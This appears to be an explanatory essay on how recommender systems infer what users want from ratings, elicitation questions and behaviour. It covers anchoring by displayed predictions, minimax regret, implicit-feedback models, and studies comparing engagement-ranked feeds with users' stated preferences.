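Averaging doesn't help if something pushes all the ratings in the same direction. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley and colleagues, 2003) tested whether a system's own predictions do this. In one experiment, people rated films they had already rated. They were highly consistent when no prediction was on the screen, according to a later summary in the slides *Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems*. When a prediction was shown, they tended to rate towards it, whether or not it was accurate. The choice of rating scale mattered less, since people rated fairly consistently across scales.

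Suppose Joe would have rated a film 3, but he sees a predicted rating of 4 and rates it 4. The system counts its prediction as perfect, so its measured accuracy improves even though it now has a less accurate record of Joe's preferences. It then uses his rating to predict other people's.

But Cosley and colleagues also found that users could detect manipulated predictions. Joseph Konstan, one of the researchers, suggested in Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad* that manipulation might influence people in the short term but would make them lose trust in the system.

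People in the re-rating experiment had to recall films from memory, so they had reason to treat the prediction as a hint, but the effect probably wouldn't disappear if they had just watched the films. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Bockstedt, Curley and Zhang, 2019) cites earlier research in which recommendations distorted ratings even after people had consumed the item. The paper investigates whether displaying ratings differently could reduce the bias. The simplest precaution is to hide the prediction until the user has rated the item, although a user who saw it when choosing the film may still remember it.

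### The same rating from two people

Joe and his sister Ann may both rate a film 4 even though it is worth more to one of them than to the other.

Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) note in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* that a person's utility function is unique only up to positive affine transformations. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't change the choices they imply. By convention, each person's best outcome gets a 1 and their worst gets a 0. A utility of 0.8 therefore locates an item between that person's own best and worst outcomes, but it doesn't measure how much they care about the difference. Star ratings have the same limitation.

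This doesn't matter when the system chooses for Joe alone, because it only compares his utilities with each other. It also matters little for predicting ratings, because a program can allow for a harsh critic by measuring each rating against that person's average, as the baseline in latent factor models does. This adjustment makes Joe's ratings easier to predict without making them comparable with Ann's.

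The problem appears when a system adds up ratings from different people. Say Joe and Ann want to watch a film together. Joe rates one film 5 and another 3, while Ann rates them 3 and 4. The first film wins by 8 points to 7. But if each point is worth £1 to Joe and £3 to Ann, choosing the first film gains Joe £2 and costs Ann £3. Money provides a common unit here, but using it gives more weight to people who have more of it. Average model loss, which Boutilier and colleagues used to compare methods, also counts a point lost by one user the same as a point lost by another.

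### Risk

Choosing the film with the highest mean rating treats each extra point as equally valuable. But if ratings of 1, 3 and 5 correspond to utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1 for Joe, he should prefer a film he is certain to rate 3 to one he is equally likely to rate 1 or 5, although both have a mean rating of 3.

The fix is to replace each rating r with its utility u(r) before taking the average, but u is hard to learn. In the classic method, the standard gamble, a person states what chance of a 5 (with a 1 otherwise) would be exactly as good as a certain 3. Joe would have to answer 70%. Averaging the raw ratings still gives the right answer when the film with the highest mean is no riskier than the others.

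The average also requires probabilities, which a system may not have for a new kind of user or product. Minimax regret doesn't need them. For each option, the system works out the most utility the person could lose by getting it instead of their best option, under any utility function that is still possible. It then recommends the option with the smallest such loss. *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features* (Boutilier, 2009) gives an example with three options and three possible utility functions.

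| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Option 2 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Option 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

A rule based only on the lowest utility in each row would choose option 3. Minimax regret chooses option 2, which is never more than one point worse than the best option. But if the system knew that function 1 was 90% likely and the others 5% each, option 1 would have a higher expected utility than option 2 (7.35 versus 6.7). Minimax regret doesn't use these probabilities, so it makes more sense when the system has no good probabilities or when a guarantee matters more than the average.

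### Attributes that interact

Additive utility gives each attribute its own score and adds up the scores. Suppose a traveller has these utilities for four flights:

| | Coach | Business |
|---|---|---|
| Short flight | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Long flight | 0.2 | 0.7 |

No additive utility function fits this table. In an additive function, moving from coach to business adds the same amount on every flight, but here it adds 0.1 on a short flight and 0.5 on a long one.

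The best-fitting additive scores, by squared error, are 0.7 and 1.0 for the short flights and 0.3 and 0.6 for the long ones. They rank the four flights correctly, so an assistant can use them to pick the best flight when all four cost the same. But they add 0.3 for business class on every flight. If the fare difference is worth 0.2 to the traveller, an assistant with this model will upgrade the short flight too, and the traveller will lose 0.1. If the fare difference is below 0.1 or above 0.5, the assistant makes the same choice with either model.

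Interactions between attributes can also reverse a preference. Boutilier's lecture slides *Utility Elicitation* (2014) give the example of a buyer who prefers red to blue in a two-door car but blue to red in a four-door car. Any additive utility function must rank the two colours the same way in both cars.

The slides also give an exact test for additivity. It uses lotteries, which are gambles over outcomes. A person's utility is additive if and only if they are indifferent between any two lotteries that give each attribute value the same probability. Take these two:

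- an even chance of a short flight in coach or a long flight in business;
- an even chance of a short flight in business or a long flight in coach.

Both options give a 50% chance of a long flight and a 50% chance of business class. This traveller values the first option at 0.75 and the second at 0.55, so the test fails.

To see why passing the test is enough, fix a reference outcome, such as a short flight in coach. Indifference between the two lotteries means that

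u(long, business) + u(short, coach) = u(long, coach) + u(short, business),

and therefore

u(long, business) = u(long, coach) + u(short, business) − u(short, coach).

The right-hand side is a score for length plus a score for class, minus a constant. The same argument works for any pair of values, so the whole function is additive. For this traveller, the equation would give a long business flight a utility of 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.3, but its true utility is 0.7.

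Context raises the same problem. Suppose Joe rates a violent thriller 5 when he watches alone and 1 when his children are in the room. He rates a family comedy 3 alone and 5 with the children. If half his evenings are with the children, the thriller averages 3 and the comedy 4, so a system that ignores context always recommends the comedy. A system that takes into account who is in the room can recommend the thriller when he is alone and the comedy when he is with the children, which raises his average rating from 4 to 5. It can do this by treating context as another attribute, but it then has only about half as many ratings for each situation.

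### Generalized additive utility

A more flexible model, generalized additive independence (GAI), keeps the sum but lets each term cover a group of attributes. The groups can overlap. For a flight, the function might be

u(flight) = u₁(length, class) + u₂(class, luggage) + u₃(departure time).

The first term can hold all four numbers in the flight table. The model is additive if every attribute has its own group, and it can represent any utility function if one group contains all the attributes. The lottery test now compares lotteries that give the same probabilities to each combination of values within a group.

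Overlapping groups of attributes make it hard to ask about one group at a time. In an example from Boutilier's lecture slides, a red two-door car with 280 horsepower has a utility of 10, made up of 6 for "red, two doors" and 4 for "two doors, 280 horsepower". The split could just as well be 9 and 1, because adding 3 to every two-door entry in the first group and subtracting 3 from every two-door entry in the second leaves each car's total unchanged. A question about the value of "red, two doors" on its own therefore has no definite answer.

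Braziunas and Boutilier solve this by asking about one group while holding its neighbours, the attributes that share a group with any of its members, at reference levels. In the flight example, luggage is a neighbour of length and class. If the reference level is one checked bag, the system can ask two kinds of local question:

- **Comparison:** With one checked bag and everything else equal, would you prefer a short flight in coach or a long flight in business?
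- **Bound:** With one checked bag and everything else equal, would you prefer a long flight in business to a gamble with a 60% chance of a short flight in business and a 40% chance of a long flight in coach?

The gamble uses the best and worst combinations in the group. On a scale where these score 1 and 0, our traveller values a long business flight at (0.7 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or about 0.71, so should choose it over the gamble. From that choice, the system can infer that the flight's score is at least 0.6.

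Local questions give each group of attributes a scale from 0 to 1 but don't show how much one group matters relative to another. To learn that, the system has to ask global questions about complete outcomes and find the utility of each group's best and worst combinations, with all other attributes at their reference levels. Global questions are the hardest for users to answer. Braziunas and Boutilier cite research suggesting that people can meaningfully compare outcomes with no more than five or six attributes, and a rental car in their experiment had 26. Bound questions are also harder than comparisons, because the user has to think about a numerical probability.

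Larger groups of attributes also require more scores. If two attributes have nine possible values each, an additive model needs 18 scores, and a model that groups them needs 81.

To avoid asking for all of these numbers, Braziunas and Boutilier used minimax regret to choose questions as well as recommendations. At each step, the program finds its current recommendation and the rival that could beat it by the most. It then asks about the score whose answer could reduce that gap the most. For example, if a score could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, a question about the midpoint halves the width of the range from 0.6 to 0.3. If the group has a weight of 0.4 and the score counts once in the comparison, the program estimates that the answer could reduce regret by up to 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

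They tested this on a car rental problem with about 61 billion possible configurations, 13 groups of attributes and 378 parameters. The largest possible regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, even with strategies that asked only local questions. Local comparisons alone were very effective for the first ten or so questions and then fell behind. Only strategies that included global questions reduced regret to zero. Finding the new recommendation after each answer took about one second.

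This experiment used simulated users with randomly drawn utilities, so the results don't show how real people cope with the questions. The program also received the groups in advance, whereas a real designer would first have to find out which attributes interact, perhaps separately for each user.

The method learns only from answers to questions, not from behaviour or other users' data. Braziunas and Boutilier recommend minimax regret when probabilities over utility functions are hard to obtain. They list using such probabilities to guide questions as future work, and other users' data could be one source of them. The method could also use behaviour. In his lecture slides, Boutilier treats an observed choice as evidence that the chosen item was at least as good as the alternatives, which is the same kind of constraint a comparison question produces.

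### Features that users define for themselves

Even a GAI model can represent preferences only in terms of the attributes in the catalogue. A car buyer may care about "safety", which isn't one of them. In Boutilier's 2009 slides, one buyer takes safety to mean front and side airbags, a good crash rating for rear passengers and suitable child restraints. Another takes it to mean particular brakes, high-performance tyres and an automatic fuel shutoff.

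He models this by adding a bonus to the ordinary utility function:

u(x) = r(x) + b × c(x).

Here r(x) is the utility of the car's catalogue attributes, c(x) is 1 if the buyer considers the car safe and 0 if not, and b is how much safety is worth to that buyer. The system can learn the buyer's definition of "safe" by showing them cars and asking whether they consider each one safe.

The system often doesn't need the full definition of "safe" to make a recommendation. Suppose safety adds 0.2 to a car's score. Without that bonus, the best car scores 0.9, and no car that might count as safe scores more than 0.6. A safe car can therefore reach at most 0.8, so the system can recommend the first car without asking what "safe" means. Boutilier therefore argues against fully learning either the definition or the rest of the utility function before starting on the other.

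Some features have no definition of this kind. Boutilier and his wife disagree about which cars are cute, and no list of catalogue attributes would settle the disagreement. He proposes applying collaborative filtering to the feature itself. The system collects many people's judgements of which cars are cute, predicts which ones this buyer would call cute, and uses the prediction as an attribute. He called the early results encouraging, but they came from artificial data. Catalogue attributes are enough when buyers already think in those terms, as they might about price or the number of seats.

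### Preferences formed while answering

All the models so far assume that the person has a utility function before the first question, and that the answers reveal it. Boutilier's lecture slides summarise several well-known experiments that give reasons to doubt this.

In one experiment, business executives wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers and then bid for wine and chocolate in a mock auction. Those with numbers above 50 bid 60% to 120% more than the others. This is anchoring, the influence of an arbitrary number on a later judgement. People's film ratings also shift towards a displayed prediction, which looks like a similar effect, although a prediction contains some information.

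People's choices also depend on how the options are worded. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When it was described as letting 400 people die, 78% preferred the gamble. If a single group had answered both versions this way, at least half of them would have reversed their choice. No utility function over the outcomes can produce that reversal, because the outcomes are identical.

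In a third experiment, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $5.79 to sell it, while people without one offered $2.25. An assistant would therefore buy a user a $4 mug if it had asked how much they would sell one for, but not if it had asked how much they would pay.

These results may mean that people have stable preferences and the questions bias their answers. In that case, the system can include the bias in its response model, or ask the question in several ways and compare the answers. Or people may have no precise preference for a mug or a bottle of wine until someone asks, so there is no correct value to recover. The mug experiment gives some support to each interpretation. When the sellers received tokens with a fixed monetary value instead of mugs, the gap disappeared, so people can answer consistently when they know what a thing is worth. It is unclear how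 many of the choices a recommender deals with are more like mugs than tokens.

If preferences form during questioning, it may be better to show people real options early and let them react. In critiquing systems, the user sees an option and responds with something like "I'd prefer a smaller one". Boutilier lists the lack of any "exploration or construction of preferences" as a drawback of standard questions. He says conversational systems address this, but considers their foundations in decision theory weak. It's hard to define a question's value when asking it changes the utility function used to measure that value.

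### The case for simple models

Boutilier's slides also describe a user study he ran with Braziunas, from which he concluded that additive models are "not realistic" but that the machinery needed to elicit GAI models soundly is "overkill". Participants found minimax regret reasonably intuitive and reached near-optimal decisions with much less time and effort than they needed to search a small database themselves. The slides give no figures, and the study was still under review, but this is at least evidence from real users, reported by someone who helped develop the more complex method.

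With little data, a simpler model can also make better recommendations, as the 40-type model did after one or two ratings in the EachMovie experiment. A model with more parameters can describe Joe more precisely, but it needs more evidence.

In addition, a model that is simple in one set of terms can be flexible in another. Vendrov and colleagues point out that linear utility may be restrictive when the attributes come from a catalogue, as opposed to a representation learned from data. The flight table shows why. Let "long" equal 1 for a long flight and "business" equal 1 for business class, with 0 otherwise. Then

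u = 0.8 − 0.6 × long + 0.1 × business + 0.4 × (long and business)

reproduces all four utilities exactly. The function is still a weighted sum, but one of its features is a combination of two attributes. A latent factor model can learn features like this from many people's ratings without asking anyone about them, provided that the interaction is common enough to leave a pattern in the data.

A rough model may even be enough for a serious decision, if there are only a few sensible options. Boutilier's lecture slides describe work by Urszula Chajewska and colleagues from 1998 on choices about prenatal testing. Clinical decision analysts had elicited 55 usable utility functions, each covering 22 outcomes. Only four of the 18 possible testing strategies were best for anyone in the database. The researchers grouped the utility functions so that each group had one strategy that was nearly optimal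 for everyone in it, and built a short decision tree to assign each new patient to a group. A patient might need to answer only a few questions, such as whether she is under 40 or which of two outcomes she prefers.

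## What does behaviour reveal, and where does it mislead?

Most users of a service answer few questions or none, but they all leave a record of what they watched, bought or skipped. A system needs a response model to learn from this record, as it does for answers, but the right model is harder to guess. A rating of 5 means roughly "I liked it", but if a film played to the end, Joe may have liked it, his sister may have chosen it, or he may have fallen asleep.

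### From viewing time to preference

Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, built a recommender for a digital television service that had no ratings. They argued that more viewing makes it more likely that a person likes a programme, but doesn't show that they like it more, as a higher rating would. A person may watch their favourite film once and a series they quite like every week.

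They therefore turned each record into two numbers. The preference is 1 if the user watched any of the show and 0 if not. The confidence is

c = 1 + αr,

where r is how many times the user watched the show, and α = 40 worked well. If Joe watched 70% of a thriller, his preference for it is 1 with a confidence of 29. If he watched it twice, the confidence is 81. A show he has never watched gets a preference of 0 with a confidence of 1.

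The program then fits latent factor vectors as before, with each squared error multiplied by its confidence:

cost = Σ over all users and shows of c × (preference − match between the vectors)² + a penalty on large values.

The program weights an error on the show Joe watched twice 81 times as heavily as the same error on a show he never watched. It can't leave out the unwatched shows, because every remaining preference would be 1, and a model that predicts everyone likes everything would fit perfectly.

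The researchers had four weeks of viewing data from about 300,000 set-top boxes and 17,000 programmes. The average box had tuned in to about 107 programmes, less than 1% of the total. For each box, the system ranked the programmes that the box had not shown in those four weeks, and the researchers checked where the following week's viewing fell in the list. Positions run from 0% at the top to 100% at the bottom, so a random order would average 50%.

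| Method | Average position of programmes watched |
|---|---|
| Most popular first | 16.5% |
| Latent factors, viewing amounts treated like ratings | 13.4% |
| Similarity between programmes | 10.7% |
| Latent factors, preferences of 0 or 1, equal confidence | 10.5% |
| Latent factors, preferences of 0 or 1, varying confidence | 8.6% |

The viewing records also needed adjusting. Video recorders that taped the same programme for hours a day produced values of r in the hundreds, so the test used a logarithmic version of the confidence formula. With α still at 40, a hundred viewings would count about 25% more than one, instead of almost a hundred times as much. Some televisions were left on in empty rooms, so the test halved the weight of the third show after a change of channel and cut that of the fifth to about 2%.

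Surprisingly, the system predicted heavy viewers' viewing little better than most other people's. Hu and colleagues suspected that several people were sharing those televisions. They also acknowledged that their test measured how well the system predicted viewing, whereas a recommender is meant to find things people would otherwise have missed. They saw no way to measure that without studying users in depth.

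### Choices with mistakes

A more general response model is the noisily rational choice rule. It gives a formula for the pattern that Vendrov and colleagues assumed, in which people make more mistakes when two options are close in utility:

P(choose a) = e^(β × u(a)) / [ Σ over available options b of e^(β × u(b)) ].

The number β measures how reliably the person picks what they prefer. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always pick the best option. For two options the rule becomes

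P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (u(a) − u(b)))).

When β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. *Aggregation*, a chapter of Stanford University's teaching material on learning from preferences, uses the model for people's comparisons of two AI responses.

Suppose a thriller is worth one point more to Joe than a drama. He picks the thriller 73% of the time if β = 1 and 95% of the time if β = 3. If the gap is only 0.1 points and β = 1, he picks it about 52% of the time.

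The system uses the rule in reverse to infer Joe's preference from his choice. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to the thriller being worth one point more to Joe than the drama and to it being worth one point less. If he picks the thriller, the probability that he prefers it rises from 50% to 73% with β = 1 and to 95% with β = 3.

Inverse reinforcement learning applies this inference to sequences of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for what it does and learns which actions earn the most. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the actions and infers what reward would explain them. It has to use whole sequences because a single step can look odd on its own. For example, a driver going home may first head away from it to reach the motorway.

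Suppose the motorway takes 40 minutes and the coast road takes 50, and every ten minutes of driving lowers the driver's utility by one point. One hypothesis is that the driver cares only about time, and another is that they also dislike motorways as much as 20 extra minutes of driving. With β = 1, the driver would take the coast road 27% of the time under the first hypothesis and 73% under the second. If both hypotheses start out equally likely, seeing the driver take the coast road once raises the probability of the second to 73%, and three such trips raise it to 95%.

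But if roadworks had closed the motorway on all three days, the trips would show nothing about the driver's preferences.

### What was on the screen

The choice rule compares the chosen option only with the others that were available, so a service has to record what it showed people as well as what they clicked. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a platform that recommends a few items at a time, such as two, each either popular or niche. The user picks the better one. The platform knows how much popular items are worth, but not how much this user values niche ones.

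Suppose popular films are worth 6 to Joe, and there is a 30% chance that niche films are worth 9 to him and a 70% chance that they are worth 2. If the platform always shows him two popular films, he gets 6. If it shows one of each, he gets 6.9 on average (0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 6). He clicks one film either way, so a platform that counts only clicks has no reason to prefer the second approach. If it never shows Joe a niche film, it also can't learn whether he likes them.

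An item's place on the page matters too. People are more likely to look at the top of a list, so clicks there partly measure position. A simple model is

P(click) = P(the user looks at that position) × P(the user clicks, having looked).

Suppose 30% of visitors click the film in first place and 12% click the film in fourth. If everyone looks at the first film but only a third of visitors look at the fourth, the fourth is more attractive despite getting fewer clicks, because 36% of the visitors who saw it clicked it, compared with 30% for the first.

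A service can measure how much position affects clicks by randomly swapping films' places in a list. If the same films get three times as many clicks in first place as in fourth, the service can divide first-place clicks by three before comparing them with fourth-place clicks. Some visitors see a worse list because of the swaps, but without them, a film that starts at the top can stay there because its position attracts clicks.

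It is harder to interpret why someone didn't watch a show than why they did. Hu and colleagues point out that a viewer may skip a show because they dislike it, because they have never heard of it, or because they weren't free when it was on. Suppose Joe is equally likely to like or dislike a certain series. Once he notices it, he has a 60% chance of starting it if he would like it and a 5% chance if he wouldn't. If the series has been at the top of his home page for a week and he has certainly noticed it, not starting it lowers the probability that he would like it from 50% to 30%. If there was only a 10% chance that he noticed it, the probability falls only to 49%.

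Hu and colleagues gave every unwatched show the same low confidence, mainly to save computation. They suggested that a more careful version would account for whether the show was on an obscure channel or competed with one of the viewer's favourites.

### Habit and impulse

Even a perfect record of what Joe saw wouldn't be enough to infer his preferences if he often chooses things he doesn't want. *Aggregation* calls this the inversion problem and gives the example of a smart pantry that observes someone taking Doritos whenever they are available, though the person might prefer to eat something healthier. The chapter also cites studies showing that doctors' prescribing changes over the day as they get tired, so a system that learned from late-afternoon prescriptions would treat the effects of fatigue as medical judgement.

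The noisily rational rule assumes that mistakes are random, so it doesn't cover cases such as habit. A habit biases choices in a consistent direction, much as showing users a predicted rating pulls all their ratings towards it. More data then only makes the system more confident of the wrong conclusion.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item in front of it. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants. In the paper's analogy, the platform is a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping the host would take it away. Refilling would have been right if the bowl had held salad.

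A session on the platform has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested. Each item gives it an average value of v and costs it W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability q, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second phase, system 2 has had enough, but system 1 keeps going with probability p after each item. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W and gives system 2 nothing. Therefore

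session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net utility is below zero, system 2 decides not to visit. The table gives some results for v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds system 2's interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
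| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, when sessions on a platform grow from five items to ten, their length doesn't show whether the user's benefit has doubled or disappeared. If the platform keeps raising its content's moreishness (its pull to consume more) because sessions get longer, it will reach the point where the user gains nothing, and one step further the user suddenly quits. The model assumes that the platform aims only to make its users happy, so the failure comes entirely from treating behaviour as preference.

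Moreishness can benefit the user if moreish content is also more enjoyable. Suppose v = 2 + p and q = 0.8. The user is then best off when p is about 0.55, with a net utility of 6.5 instead of 5. Session length peaks when p is about 0.90, where net utility is again zero.

The model proves what can happen, and it simplifies a person into two selves. Data is needed to determine how often real platforms are in the bad case.

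### Engagement compared with what people say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). At the time, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed, mixed the two sets in random order and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

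People wanted the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly more than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary). But they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the political tweets in the chronological set, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

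So people's wish to see the tweets didn't increase as much as the time they spent, and on politics the two moved in opposite directions. The audit doesn't show that engagement is worthless as evidence, though, because the algorithm did at least as well as the chronological feed overall. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they judged tweets one by one in a survey instead of scrolling past them.

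Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the same platform under its new name, X. According to 404 Media (2026), they recruited 715 active American users in September and October 2024 and collected their algorithmic and "Following" feeds. The participants also filled in a questionnaire about their values. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values. Epstein's explanation is that people often reply to posts that make them angry, and the algorithm gives replies much more weight than likes, although replies make up less than 7% of interactions.

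In effect, X had a poor response model for replies. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, responded in August 2026 that the company had since given predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times as much weight. He said this had greatly reduced the problem. The change makes sense because a reply to a friend is more likely to show interest than a reply to a stranger. Engadget's writer had not noticed an improvement, and neither the writer nor Bier offered measurements.

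Both studies compared feeds but did not assign people to them. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a field experiment in which William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American users to three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. They built the feeds for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders write their own ranking algorithms. One feed maximised predicted engagement, another was chronological, and the third reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters.

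Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. After the election, people on the third feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people on the engagement feed did. Yet the engagement feed did not significantly change how much participants posted, liked or shared, so a platform that looked only at those actions would have missed the difference in enjoyment. Bluesky's users lean left, so these effects may be larger or smaller on other networks.

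*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports another randomised experiment, in which moving people from a chronological to an algorithmic feed for seven weeks increased their engagement and shifted their political opinions. Some of what a platform records may therefore be a product of its own feed.

### Return visits

A platform might be able to separate utility from engagement by looking at when people come back, without asking them anything. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, system 1 can prolong a session, but system 2 decides whether to start one. The nine-item session with a utility of 1 and the ten-item session with a utility of 10 look almost the same while they last. If people return sooner after more valuable sessions, the platform can distinguish the two by the time until the next visit.

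Agarwal and colleagues (2024) developed a recommender based on this idea. According to Milli and colleagues, its statistical model of when users return is meant to assess whether recommendations match people's deeper, more reflective preferences. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) uses a related model, in which a person's rate of use rises when the utility of what they consumed exceeds a natural rate of decay, and falls otherwise. In this model, interest also declines with long use, so more consumption now can lead to less later.

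The approach depends on return visits being deliberate. Someone who opens an app by reflex returns often without deciding to, and notifications cause the same problem. Return visits are also a weak signal for services that people need only occasionally, since a traveller who books the perfect holiday may not come back for a year. Each gap between visits follows dozens of items, so it takes many visits to work out which of them were worth seeing.

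### Why behaviour alone isn't enough

Every correction so far has assumed something that didn't come from the behaviour itself, such as that people start sessions deliberately. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) restates an earlier result by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that some assumption of this kind is always necessary.

The choice rule shows why. Suppose Joe picks the thriller over the drama 73% of the time. That fits β = 1 and a thriller worth one point more than the drama. It also fits β = 0.5 and a thriller worth two points more, but this difference is harmless because the scale of one person's utilities is arbitrary. A third fit is β = −1 and a drama worth one point more, which would mean Joe tends to pick what he likes less. That sounds absurd, but all three accounts predict exactly the same choices, so watching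 him longer can't rule any of them out.

The general argument divides a person into what they want and how they turn wants into actions, including their mistakes. Together these determine behaviour, but different combinations can produce the same behaviour. In terms of entropy,

H(wants and decision-making) > H(behaviour).

Suppose Joe either likes or dislikes thrillers, and either picks what he likes or what he dislikes, with all four combinations equally likely. That is two bits of uncertainty. Finding out whether he watches thrillers removes one bit, but the probability that he likes them is still 50%.

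Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour doesn't separate their preferences from their mistakes. "Joe wants to do exactly what he does" is hardly more complicated than a description of Joe's behaviour, while a true account is more complicated because it has to describe both his tastes and his lapses. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that designers have to add what they call normative assumptions, for example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is angry, and that this is bad. People unconsciously make so many of these assumptions that writing them all down would be prohibitively complex.

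The usual reply is that narrow tasks need only a few assumptions about how people's choices reflect their preferences. If the system starts with a 95% probability that Joe picks what he likes, seeing him watch a thriller gives a 95% probability that he likes thrillers. An assistant that books trains can assume that people seldom pay extra for a slower train by mistake. The assumption will sometimes be wrong, but the damage is small and the traveller can complain.

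This reply works where mistakes are rare and have little to do with what the system offers. It is much weaker for a feed that selects whatever people are most likely to watch, because that includes videos that exploit their weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a service that recommends one video a day from 1,000 new ones. A user's chance of finishing a video depended equally on how well it matched their tastes and how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, matched the ones they fall for. When a system that knew everything about the user chose the video they were most likely to finish, they finished it 77% of the time. When it chose the video they would like best, they finished it only 46% of the time.

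The first system left users worse off than if they had done something else, with an average score of −2.4, and the second left them better off, at about +3. A third system, which started with no information and learned only from what people finished, came to behave more like the first. The negative score depends on the value the researchers assumed for people's other activities. If those activities were worth five points less, both scores would be positive, but the gap between them would be the same.

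### The case against trusting statements instead

Behaviour is ambiguous, but what people say can also mislead. Gorman and Armstrong note that people often don't state what they really want, and that stated preferences explain their behaviour poorly. The Netflix Prize was about predicting ratings, but Netflix found behaviour more useful for its business. It shifted its focus to engagement, then to whether customers kept subscribing.

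Milli and colleagues examined what would happen if Twitter chose tweets based on what people said they wanted. From the roughly 20 tweets each person had judged, they built a timeline of the ten that person most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's timeline, but almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

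They contrast this with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by engagement increased content from people of the user's own race or religion, and ranking by stated preferences reduced it. People may therefore favour their own race or religion largely by reflex, but they seem to endorse favouring their own political side when asked. Milli and colleagues caution that their pool of tweets was small and that the algorithm had picked about half of it, so it may have contained few civil tweets from political opponents. The problem largely disappeared when they broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones. That fix relies on a judgement about what is good for the user or for society, not on the user's own statements.

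Statements are also scarce, since few people fill in surveys or press a "do not recommend" button. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) gets around this by asking people how they prioritise a set of basic values and then ranking posts accordingly. But a broad value may be a poor guide to a particular post. Someone who cares about tolerance may want to read about an intolerant speech. Likewise, users in the X study may have wanted to see some of the posts that conflicted with their values.

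Finally, people's statements about what they want can also be misleading. Suppose Joe says he wants more documentaries, saves a dozen to his list and watches comedies every night. Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumes that his considered view is his real preference. He may indeed be weak-willed, but he may instead have described the person he would like to be. Asking him the next morning whether he was glad he watched the comedy would help, because he wouldn't have to predict his own tastes. But it wouldn't reveal anything about the documentaries, which he still hasn't watched.

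## How can answers, behaviour and other users' data be combined in one estimate?

A film service that has asked Joe a question, recorded a click and studied thousands of other members still has to make a single recommendation, so it needs a single estimate of what he wants. The update rule for one rating extends to this case. Other users supply the prior, and each answer or action multiplies it by its own response model:

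P(type | all the evidence) ∝ P(type) × [ product over answers of P(answer | type) ] × [ product over actions of P(action | type) ].

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The system calculates the right-hand side for each type and divides by the total, so the probabilities sum to 1. The result is a joint posterior, a single set of probabilities based on all three sources. Other users' data usually contributes to the response models too, because the service learns from past members how often each type likes or clicks a film.

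In the two-type example, Joe was 60% likely to be an A before the service asked him anything, and 87.1% likely after he said he liked film Q. He then clicks on the trailer for film Y, as 30% of As and 60% of Bs would. Multiplying the probability of each type by its click rate gives 0.871 × 0.3 = 0.261 for A and 0.129 × 0.6 = 0.077 for B, so the probability that he is an A falls to 77.1%. The service still recommends film X, which has an expected rating of 4.31, compared with 2.69 for Y.

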